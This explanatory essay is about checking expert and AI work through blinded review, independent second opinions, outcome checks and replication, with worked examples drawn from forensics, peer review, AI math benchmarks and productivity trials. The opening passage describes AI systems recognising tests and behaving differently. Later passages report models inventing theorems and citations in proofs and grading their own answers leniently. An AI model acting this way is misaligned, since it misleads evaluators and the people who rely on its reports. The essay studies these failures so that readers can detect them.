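An AI system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because a model may have seen many test questions in training and learned a particular way of answering them. People also behave differently under observation, as surgical teams may have done while researchers were studying their checklist. But a model may detect details that the test's designers never noticed, while a human expert usually has to be told about an audit.

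If a system recognises tests, good results show how it behaves when tested and may be weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise. More attacks will not fix this, because each one has the same weakness. Bad results are still informative, because they show that the system can fail even when it recognises the test.

The company can make its tests resemble real work by building them from old requests and real data. It should also compare the system's test results with a random audit of its ordinary analyses. If experts find errors in 1% of the test answers but in 6% of comparable everyday ones, the tests understate the system's error rate, either because the system recognised them or because they were too easy. If the two rates are similar, the company has some reassurance about common errors but little about rare ones, which random audits seldom catch.

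## Blinded and independent second opinions

Blinding means hiding facts from the checker that should not affect the verdict, such as who made the work. A human reviewer may reach a different verdict after recognising an author, and an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Blinding makes each opinion more reliable, but two blinded reviewers can still overlook the same fault. Their agreement is strong evidence only if they are also independent, meaning that when one makes a mistake, the other is no more likely than usual to make it too.

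The FBI used neither blinded nor independent second opinions in 2004, when it examined a fingerprint from a bag of detonators found after the Madrid train bombings. An examiner matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Two more FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man. The last three experts knew that somebody had already declared a match, so their opinions added much less evidence than three independent ones would have.

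### A famous name on the manuscript

Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin tested how authors' names affected reviewers at a computer science conference in 2017. Each of the 500 submissions went to four reviewers, two who could see the names and two who could not. Those who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors (1.63 times the odds), top universities (1.58) and top companies (2.10). The factor of 2.10 means that if 30% of blinded reviewers would recommend a paper from a top company, about 47% of those who saw the names would.

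Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) had more than 500 researchers review the same finance manuscript, written by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known research associate, Sabiou Inoua. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's.

Nobody knows whether the manuscript deserved publication, so the experiment doesn't show which reviewers were right. A laureate's name may be some evidence of quality, but an editor can take it into account after reading the reviews. If three reviewers have each taken it into account, the editor counts the same fact three times and believes that three people have examined the argument.

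The company's reviewers don't see famous names, but they may see that an analysis came from the newest model, that the model gave it 95% confidence, or that the head of sales is waiting for it.

### What the examiner should see, and when

In a 2006 experiment, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier. The researchers told them it was the pair from the Mayfield error. Only one examiner still called it a match. Three said the prints came from different people, and one could not decide. Five examiners are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the prints had not changed, so what the examiners were told must have influenced at least some of them.

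Dror and Greg Hampikian (2011) found something similar in DNA analysis. In a rape case, analysts who knew that another man had implicated the suspect concluded that they could not exclude the suspect as a source of a mixed sample. The researchers gave the same data to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. One agreed with the original analysts, four found the data inconclusive, and twelve excluded the suspect.

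Dan Krane and colleagues proposed a remedy called sequential unmasking in 2008. The analyst examines the trace from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's sample. An analyst who sees the suspect's clear sample first may start to find its features in the blurred trace. The analyst records any later change of mind alongside the original notes. Analysts need some context, such as whether a print came from a curved bottle, so a case manager who won't do the comparison reads the file and decides what to pass on.

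The company could use the same idea for its important analyses.

1. A colleague who won't review the analysis removes the model's name, its stated confidence, the manager's name and any earlier reviewer's comments.

2. The reviewer reads the manager's question and a description of the data, then writes down which comparison would answer the question and what else could explain the result.

3. The reviewer reads the methods and the figures with the written conclusion still hidden, and records a verdict.

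4. The reviewer then sees the conclusion and the earlier comments. The reviewer can change the verdict but has to give a reason, and the company keeps both versions.

In the price rise example, a reviewer who wrote "compare with customers whose price did not change" before reading the analysis will notice that the south is missing, but one who starts by reading a well-written page about the north may not. The procedure takes longer than an ordinary review, and a model's writing style may still identify it as the author.

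### Two committees, the same papers

The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, have twice measured how much the decision on a paper depends on who reviews it. In 2014 they sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

The two committees agreed on 74% of the papers, but they would have agreed on 65% if each had accepted its share, about 22.5%, at random, because both would have rejected most papers. They were more consistent about rejection than acceptance. When one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it only about 17% of the time.

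The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and a different committee would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

These committees judged importance and originality as well as correctness, so a check for plain errors should be more consistent. The conference could discover the disagreement only because neither committee saw the other's decisions. If all the reviewers had discussed each paper together, they would have produced one list, and nobody would have known how much of it depended on chance.

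### First Proof

Mathematicians have built an unusually careful system of blinded review for AI work. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not yet put online. Anyone could try to answer them with an AI system. A human expert had to judge each proof, because correct proofs of the same statement can look quite different, but the organisers set up no formal grading.

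According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI thought at least six of its ten answers were probably correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one of them. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the test's organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said of the errors, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!"

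For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the tests themselves and hired referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how four AI systems tackled ten unpublished problems and produced 39 solutions, one fewer than planned because of a technical fault. The organisers gave the solutions animal names, and two or three specialists reviewed each one. The editors then gave each solution one of four verdicts.

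| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | The errors are few and easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | The strategy may work, but carrying it out needs significant repair | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

When referees were unsure whether a gap was minor or major, the organisers told them to imagine another specialist repairing it. If the referees would need to see the repair, the gap was major. The company could use this rule to decide which analyses to accept subject to changes.

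Many referees noticed that the solutions covered routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones. On a geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The invented theorem was essentially what the system had to prove. On a probability problem, it cited a result that holds "almost everywhere" as though it held everywhere. The whole proof depended on that error, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble finding it.

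Detail doesn't show that a proof is sound, so a non-expert with one hour of a specialist's time should spend it on the places where the text is brief, such as a claim that follows "by standard arguments" or a citation that most of the proof depends on. Similarly, if an analysis has a full page on data cleaning and one sentence on the comparison group, the specialist should check the comparison group.

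The referees did not know which system had written each solution, but they knew that all the solutions came from AI. The test therefore doesn't show how they would have judged the same proofs from a colleague. The editors, who gave the final verdicts, could see which system was which. The referees' opinions were not completely independent, because they could ask each other mathematical questions, though only for clarification. One referee was shocked that a solution did not cite the referee's own paper. The organisers had limited the effect of such reactions by ruling that a correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below "minor revisions", however bad its citations.

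### A penalty for wrong proofs

The third batch followed in October 2026, with five systems and ten new problems. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so good writing couldn't make up for a false step. A wrong answer could now score below zero, to encourage systems to give no answer when they had no proof (First Proof, 2026).

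*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for an unanswered problem. A solution counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. If a sound proof earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system should submit whenever it is more than 50% sure its proof is sound.

| System | Correct | Not submitted |
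|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic system that calls several models | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 0 |
| MerLean, an academic system | 4 | not stated |
| Siege, from Anthropic | 3 | 5 |
| Humanize, built on an open-weight model | 0 | not stated |

Siege withheld five of its ten answers, and three of the five it submitted were correct. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten problems and got seven right. Ten problems are too few to show whether withholding answers made Siege more reliable. But each withheld proof saves two or three specialists from reading it, and their time is the scarce resource. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36, while thirty reviewers met for two days to grade the solutions.

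### Expert verdicts on other AI work

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) uses blinded comparison to test AI systems on ordinary professional tasks from 44 occupations. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the AI system's finished work with a human expert's, without being told which is which. When OpenAI introduced the test, the best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied in 71%.

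Two professionals who compared the same two pieces of work agreed only 71% of the time, so a single preference is weak evidence about either one. A preference also doesn't show that the chosen work is correct, since an expert who compares two analyses of the price rise may choose the clearer one even if both leave out the south.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The papers' authors, who were best placed to notice such an omission, judged the results. The agents did all of the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Checking only whether the code ran would have missed the problems.

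Authors are excellent critics of other attempts at their own question because they know where it is easy to go wrong. But they may prefer their own approach, and nobody could hide from them that someone else had attempted their question. A company that relies on such verdicts should add a specialist who has no answer of their own to defend. Two papers are far too few to establish how often agents fail at research.

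### How many errors are left

Two reviewers who read the same long report separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed, just as two red teams can. If one reviewer lists 12 errors and the other lists 10, with 6 on both lists, they have found 16 different errors. If they worked independently, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, so both missed about 4.

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

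The reviewers found 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

If both reviewers tend to find the same easy errors, the estimate can be much too low. Suppose the report contains 10 easy errors and 20 hard ones. The first reviewer finds 8 easy and 4 hard errors, and the second finds 7 easy and 3 hard ones. Even if chance alone decides which errors of each kind they find, they will have about 6 in common (5.6 easy and 0.6 hard). The counts are the same as before, so the formula still gives 20, but 14 errors remain instead of 4.

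The calculation leaves out errors that neither reviewer could ever find, however many there are, so the estimate can be too low. It will be far too high if one reviewer reads only the code and the other only the statistics, because they will find few or no errors in common.

The company should therefore treat the remaining 4 as a reason to keep looking, not as the most that could be left. It also has to collect both lists before the reviewers talk, because if one reviewer sees the other's list, the two lists will overlap more and the report will seem almost clean.

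### What ten reviewers are worth

Suppose the company averages the scores that *n* reviewers give the same work, and each score has a random error with variance *v*. If the errors are independent, the average has variance *v*/*n*. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, which makes the average as precise as one from *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent reviewers.

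effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones.

| Reviewers | No correlation | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between reviewers' errors is 0.5, no number of reviewers will be more reliable than two independent ones. Two people with different training, whose errors are unrelated, do better than a hundred of these reviewers.

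Correlation also reduces the value of a second yes-or-no verdict. The $200 reviewer misses 30% of wrong analyses. If an independent second reviewer had the same catch rate, the two together would miss 9%. If the two reviewers' misses correlated at 0.5, they would miss 19.5%.

After one review of the 200 important analyses, the company accepts 177, of which 6 are wrong. Having a second reviewer read all 177 would cost $35,400. An independent reviewer would catch about 4 of the 6 errors and reject 8 or 9 sound analyses. If each false rejection costs $1,000, the second review is worth buying only if each error would cost more than about $10,500. If the two reviewers' misses correlate at 0.5, and their false alarms do too, that threshold is about $18,900. With $10,000 at stake per error, the company should not buy a second review of all 177 in either case, but it may well want an independent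 second opinion on a few larger decisions.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. A second model from another vendor is therefore a weaker safeguard than a second consultant from another firm, and it may become weaker still as models improve.

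In First Proof's second batch, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a UCLA system built on the same model both attempted a problem about weighted sums of random events. Each relied on two key lemmas of the same kind and attributed them to papers that don't contain them. The referees rejected both solutions. Someone who had simply asked both systems might have taken the second solution as confirmation of the first.

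Model graders can also share errors with one another. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron models that entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The official graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point out of seven on each of the other two. Two model-based evaluations, one by a separate jury of models, had credited both failed proofs.

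Dependence between graders can also come from shared grading instructions. The test set *QEDBench* (2026) pairs experts' grades for university-level proofs with automated grades. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote its rubrics and Gemini 3.0 Pro verified them. If both models overlooked a requirement, any grader that follows the rubric closely is likely to overlook it too, whichever company built the grader.

Models also tend to favour their own work. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models recognised their own text more often than chance, and that models that were better at this also preferred their own text more strongly. In 2025, Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for differences in quality and still found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own answers and to those of related models. Removing the model's name therefore only partly blinds the review,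 because a model may still recognise its own text.

Some of this preference is justified, because a strong model's own answer is often the better one. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers to separate justified from unjustified preference. Stronger models' preference for their own answers was more often justified. But when their own answer was wrong, they were also more likely than weaker models to prefer it. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced this problem.

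Jiang and colleagues saw how lenient self-review can be when they tested Ansatz, a system in which several AI workers build a proof from smaller results. In one version, the workers reviewed their own results and rejected 3 of 831. A fresh copy of the same model then reviewed 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20. The researchers did not choose the 206 at random, and no expert confirmed the rejections, so these figures don't give an error rate. But they suggest that a reviewer who didn't produce the work can raise objections that its producer won't, even if both are the same model.

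The full version of Ansatz used a separate reviewer, which accepted complete solutions to nine of the ten problems in each of the last two First Proof batches. No expert has graded the solutions from the third batch, so they shouldn't be compared with ProofCouncil's nine solutions, which human referees judged.

### When another run or another model helps

Running a model again helps if its errors are random. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gets it right in 60% of its runs. The majority of eleven runs will be right about 75% of the time. But if the model gets a different question right in only 40% of its runs, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time. If a company's questions are split evenly between the two kinds, taking the majority leaves overall accuracy at 50% but makes the answers more consistent, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement.

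A second model helps to the extent that it catches what the first one misses, and the company can measure this on old analyses that experts have found to be wrong. Suppose two models each miss 30 out of 100. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about 9, and the second model would catch 21 of the first one's 30 misses. If they both miss 20, the second model catches only 10. The company should repeat this for each important type of analysis, since two models may miss different coding mistakes but all the same mistakes about comparison groups.

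The second model should not see the first one's answer. It should get the question and the data and produce its own analysis, and a person should then look into any difference between the two results. Asking the second model to use another method or a different source of data makes a shared mistake less likely. Some errors come from information missing from the files, and adding more models that work from the same files won't catch them. For example, if a company's southern stores started a loyalty scheme and nobody recorded it, the company will learn about it only by asking someone who works there.

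## Judging work by its results

An outcome check judges work by what happened when somebody used it. People can see whether a bridge stands or whether the forecast rain fell without knowing how the engineer or the meteorologist reached the answer, and good writing doesn't change the outcome. Outcomes can also reflect facts missing from the records. If nobody recorded a company's loyalty scheme in the south, an analysis may miss it, but customers' behaviour will still reflect the scheme when the company acts on the analysis.

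### When results are a good guide

An outcome check works well if people can see the results soon enough to act on them. The results have to depend mainly on the work, not on luck or other people's decisions. There have to be many results, because a single good one can easily be luck. Whoever relies on the work also has to be able to survive the bad results.

| Work | Visible | Soon enough | Due to the work | Numerous | Survivable |
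|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rain forecast | Yes | Next day | Mostly | 365 a year | Yes |
| Road bridge | Only when it fails | Sometimes decades | Partly, since maintenance matters too | A few per designer | Often not |
| Investment in a start-up | Yes | Five to ten years | Weakly | A few a year per partner | Yes, if each is small |
| Analysis of a price rise | Only with a comparison group | Months | Partly | A few a year | Usually |

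Genoa's Morandi Bridge opened in 1967 and carried traffic for 51 years before it collapsed in August 2018, killing 43 people. The day before the collapse, anyone who judged the bridge only by its results would have called it sound.

Results that everyone can see can also mislead. Cancellations in the north visibly rose by 2 per 100 customers, but the price accounted for only 0.2 of that. Working out what would have happened otherwise may take the same expertise as the original analysis.

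The company also gets results only for work that it uses, so it usually doesn't find out when it has rejected good work. Investors can more easily see how the firms they rejected turned out. Bessemer Venture Partners publishes an "anti-portfolio" of successful firms that it turned down, including Google and Facebook.

### Venture capital

Venture capitalists are judged by their results, but those results are weak evidence of any one investor's skill. Correlation Ventures, an investment firm, looked at more than 21,000 financings from 2004 to 2013. About 65% returned less than the money invested, and only about 4% returned ten times as much or more. Horsley Bridge, which invests in venture funds, found in its own records that about 6% of investments had produced about 60% of the total return.

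Large successes are so rare that skill takes a very long time to show. Suppose an ordinary partner gets a tenfold return on 4% of investments and an excellent partner does so on 8%. Telling them apart with reasonable reliability would require the results of about 200 investments, which would take a century at two investments a year.

Funds pool the results of several partners, and their performance persists to some extent. Steven Kaplan and Antoinette Schoar (2005) found that firms whose funds did well tended to do well with the next fund too. But a fund takes about ten years to finish, and its managers usually ask for money for the next one after three or four, when most of the results are still estimates. When Robert Harris and colleagues (2020) used only the figures available when the next fund was raising money, persistence largely disappeared for buyout funds, which buy established companies,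 but some remained for venture funds.

Even when success really does persist, it need not come from good judgment. Ramana Nanda, Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson (2020) found that each extra stock-market listing among a venture firm's first ten investments predicted a listing rate up to 8% higher among its later ones. Early success came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, which the firms did not keep doing. But that success got them into later rounds and larger groups of investors, so the most likely explanation for the persistence is that good start-ups seek out investors with a record of success. The reason for a firm's success matters a great deal when judging whether a partner can recognise sound battery chemistry, even if it may not matter to someone choosing a fund.

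Because results arrive so late, investors look at what other investors are doing. Theranos, founded by Elizabeth Holmes, said it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. It raised more than $700 million, and in 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion. Its backers included Rupert Murdoch and the Walton and DeVos families, and two former secretaries of state sat on its board. At Holmes's trial, a manager who had helped invest $100 million for the DeVos family testified that her firm hadn't hired outside experts to examine the technology. She had feared that the family would lose its chance to invest if she asked too many questions. Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' machines, and in January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

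Many of Theranos's famous backers were relying on one another, so their errors were correlated and their support didn't amount to separate second opinions. Outsiders could check the company's work without understanding how its machine worked, and a crude check cost only as much as a blood test. When Google Ventures was considering investing, it sent an employee to a Walgreens pharmacy that offered the service. The staff there wanted to draw blood from a vein, and Google Ventures didn't invest. In 2015 Brian Kidd and colleagues had 60 healthy adults take 22 common measurements at Theranos and at two established laboratories. Theranos reported results outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the other laboratories.

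### How many forecasts reveal skill

A forecaster who answers yes-or-no questions is much easier to judge than an investor, but ten questions are still too few. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin will get at least seven of ten right about 17% of the time, while someone who is right 60% of the time will do so only about 38% of the time. If a hundred people guess by tossing coins, on average one of them will get nine or ten right and may be mistaken for an expert.

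Suppose a checker wants to mistake a coin-tosser for a skilled forecaster at most 5% of the time and to recognise a 60% forecaster 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of forecasts is

*n* = (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 152

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The 0.5 and the square root measure how much a single result varies by chance for the coin-tosser and the forecaster, respectively. With these values, the checker needs about 150 resolved forecasts. With exactly 150, the pass mark is 86 right answers, which a coin-tosser reaches about 4% of the time and a 60% forecaster about 77% of the time. For a forecaster who is right 55% of the time, the checker needs about 620 forecasts.

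These must be separate events. Twenty forecasts about the same election may amount to little more than one.

Counting right answers also doesn't measure how confident the forecaster was. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does. For each question, the checker subtracts the stated probability from 1 if the event happened and from 0 if it didn't, then squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better.

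| Probability stated for every event | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (3 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 4 | 0.21 |
| 70% | (3 × 0.09 + 0.49) / 4 | 0.19 |
| 50% | (4 × 0.25) / 4 | 0.25 |

The first two forecasters expected every event to happen, so they have the same number of right answers, but the more cautious one scores better. Forecasters also have no reason to exaggerate their confidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, saying 70% gives an average score of 0.21, while claiming certainty gives a worse 0.30.

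Forecasters' Brier scores, where lower is better, are comparable only if the forecasters answered the same questions. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, a forecaster who gives a 2% chance of rain every morning will score about 0.02. A skilled forecaster of close elections will score far worse, because close elections are much harder to predict.

The company can use the score if its AI system has to predict something. A manager can ask for the probability that next quarter's cancellations will exceed 5 per 100, as well as why customers left, and store the answer where the system can't change it. But good predictions don't prove that an explanation is right. The system could predict next quarter's cancellations well from last quarter's and still blame the wrong cause.

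### Good decisions with bad results

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people judge a decision by how it turned out even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. They called this outcome bias. In one of their cases, a doctor decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would raise the man's life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the doctor's thinking more highly when told that the man had survived than when told that he had died.

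Without the operation, the man can expect to live 10 more years. With it, he has a 92% chance of living about 15 more years and an 8% chance of dying from the surgery, for an average of about 13.8 years. If length of life is what matters, the operation is a good choice even if he dies from it.

Results still deserve some weight, especially from a checker who can't follow the reasoning. Suppose 10% of the company's analyses are wrong. Decisions based on sound analyses turn out well 80% of the time, and those based on wrong ones turn out well 50% of the time. After a bad result, the chance that the analysis was wrong rises from 10% to about 22%, and after a good result it falls to about 6%. A bad result is therefore a reason to look again, but about 78% of bad results follow sound analyses, so a manager who punishes every failure will mostly punish good work.

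Writing down the reasons for a decision and its probability of success before the result is in helps a manager judge the decision later. After many decisions, the manager can check whether those probabilities were well calibrated, which no single result can show.

### Repeating the study

Scientists can check a finding by repeating the study with new participants or samples, which is called replication. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated experiments from economics journals and later some social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. In Many Labs 2, Richard Klein and colleagues tested for 28 psychological effects in thousands of people across 36 countries.

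| Project | Studies or effects repeated | Significant result in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration, 2015 | 100 | 36% |
| Camerer and colleagues, economics, 2016 | 18 | 61% |
| Camerer and colleagues, social science, 2018 | 21 | 62% |
| Many Labs 2, 2018 | 28 | 54% |

In the first and third projects, the effects were on average about half as large as in the original studies. A team led by Tim Errington tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 cancer papers and finished only 50, from 23 papers. None of the papers described an experiment in enough detail to repeat it without asking the authors.

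Researchers disagree about what a failed replication shows. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2016 that many of the psychology replications differed too much from the originals. In one, students in Amsterdam watched a video of Stanford students discussing admissions at Stanford. Gilbert's group thought the data were compatible with nearly all the original findings being true. Members of the replication project replied that its results did not yet justify either optimism or pessimism.

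Chance explains some of the failed replications. A replication may have a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one the original study reported. If the real effect is half that size, the chance drops to about 37%, so most attempts will fail even though the effect is real. Differences between the participants probably explain less than Gilbert and colleagues suggested. In Many Labs 2, effects that failed to replicate mostly failed everywhere they were tested, so one unsuitable group of students is unlikely to explain the failures.

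When a replication is reported as "failed", a non-expert should look at the size of the effect it found and the range of uncertainty, not just at that word. Suppose the original study reported an effect of 10. If the replication's range is −1 to 3, the original figure is very unlikely to be right for people like those in the replication. If the range is −5 to 15, it includes both zero and the original figure, so the replication adds little evidence either way.

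### Impressions, activity and results

People who use AI systems often say how much time they save. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared such impressions with measured times. Sixteen developers, who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years, listed 246 real tasks. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI tools on each one. If they had listed the tasks after the toss, a developer with an AI tool could have appeared more productive just by splitting the work into more tasks.

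The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning researchers 38%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, so a manager who relied on any of these estimates would have wrongly concluded that it saved time.

METR, which ran the trial, started a larger one in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI (with a range of uncertainty from 38% less to 9% more) and the 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect. Recruiting more developers wouldn't fix the trial's other problem, which was that some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same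 reason.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. AI saves 25% of the total time, but if the developer keeps four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, it will measure a saving of only about 8%. METR thinks its estimates are too low for this reason and that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much faster. Lower pay may also have kept people out of the study, and some developers couldn't say how long a task took because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

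Time isn't the same as value either. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they were producing with AI. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, though METR sees reasons to doubt figures that large, including evidence from the developers in its first trial.

Measures of activity can mislead as badly as impressions. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers as they adopted three generations of AI coding tools, and compared each developer with a similar one from a year earlier. The table shows how much the developers' output grew with all three generations.

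| Measure | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company that counted lines of code would conclude that its developers had become seventeen times as productive, even though they had released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes. Eastwood adds in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, the newest tools, because agents cannot release software themselves. The 30% therefore comes from the older tools.

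In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which can be worth a lot even if it has only twenty users.

How much people use a tool is an even weaker guide. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced ones became more productive. The data end in 2024, so the gap may have changed with newer tools.

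### When the laboratory gives the answer

Laboratory tests can meet all the conditions for a good outcome check. Anthropic had its models design proteins to stick to particular target molecules, and then tested the designs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports 354 confirmed successes out of 1,320 designs, or 27%. Someone who knows no chemistry can understand that figure. But Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives success rates between 0% and 90% for different targets, so the average is a poor guide to how the next target will go. A protein that sticks to its target also doesn't necessarily make a useful drug.

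A laboratory result is less helpful in a dispute over who made a discovery. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had found the system autonomously, with only high-level direction from scientists. (CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.) About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for unusual examples of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One agent noticed a regular pattern of repeated DNA beside the gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria.

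Anthropic's scientists then put the repeated DNA into *E. coli* bacteria. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, the bacteria made small RNA molecules from it, and the scientists had seen the same thing in data from a 2022 experiment on an infecting virus. This is good evidence that the repeats are active. The scientists haven't shown that the enzyme works or what the system does, so nobody knows whether it could edit genes.

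Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for years and had shared its research with Claude (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes the material as drafts and analyses on his private account. Mestre says the model may have been trained on information about his work, or Anthropic's scientists may have known more and guided the search more than "autonomous" suggests. He considers the second explanation more plausible and says he can't demonstrate that anyone took his work.

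NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' conversations, and that there is no established evidence that it used Mestre's results. Two groups can also find the same thing independently. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself, and claimed only that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the wider system.

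No further experiment on *E. coli* can settle this dispute, because the repeats would produce the same RNA whoever noticed them first. Settling it would take Mestre's dated drafts, the scientists' instructions, the agents' logs and an outside examination of the training data. A biologist looking for a new gene-editing tool can ignore the dispute, but a university deciding whether to buy an AI system for its ability to make discoveries by itself needs to know whether the system made this one that way.

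### Making mistakes survivable

A checker can judge work by its results more safely by arranging a staged release, in which a small group uses the work before everyone else does. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike instead sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and many needed repair by hand. CrowdStrike then decided to release such updates in stages.

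Like a random audit, the first stage can miss a rare fault. If the update goes to 10,000 computers first, a fault that crashes 1 in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of showing up. The first group should be chosen at random, since volunteers are often more skilled than other users and may avoid whatever causes the crash.

A holdout is a randomly chosen group that doesn't receive a change, used to show the checker what would have happened without it. Suppose the company wants to raise its price in the south, and the AI system still predicts that this will drive away 2 in every 100 customers. The company raises the price for 1,500 randomly chosen customers and keeps the old price for another 1,500, who are the holdout. If about 4 in every 100 holdout customers cancel, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the predicted one.

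If the real effect is 0.2, a typical trial will find a difference of 0.2 with a margin of error of about 1.4. That is enough to reject the claim of 2, but measuring the 0.2 would take about 120,000 customers in each group. A small holdout can therefore show that an analysis is badly wrong without showing the right answer. If the company tries twenty changes a month and keeps whichever ones look good, it will keep some that looked good only by luck.

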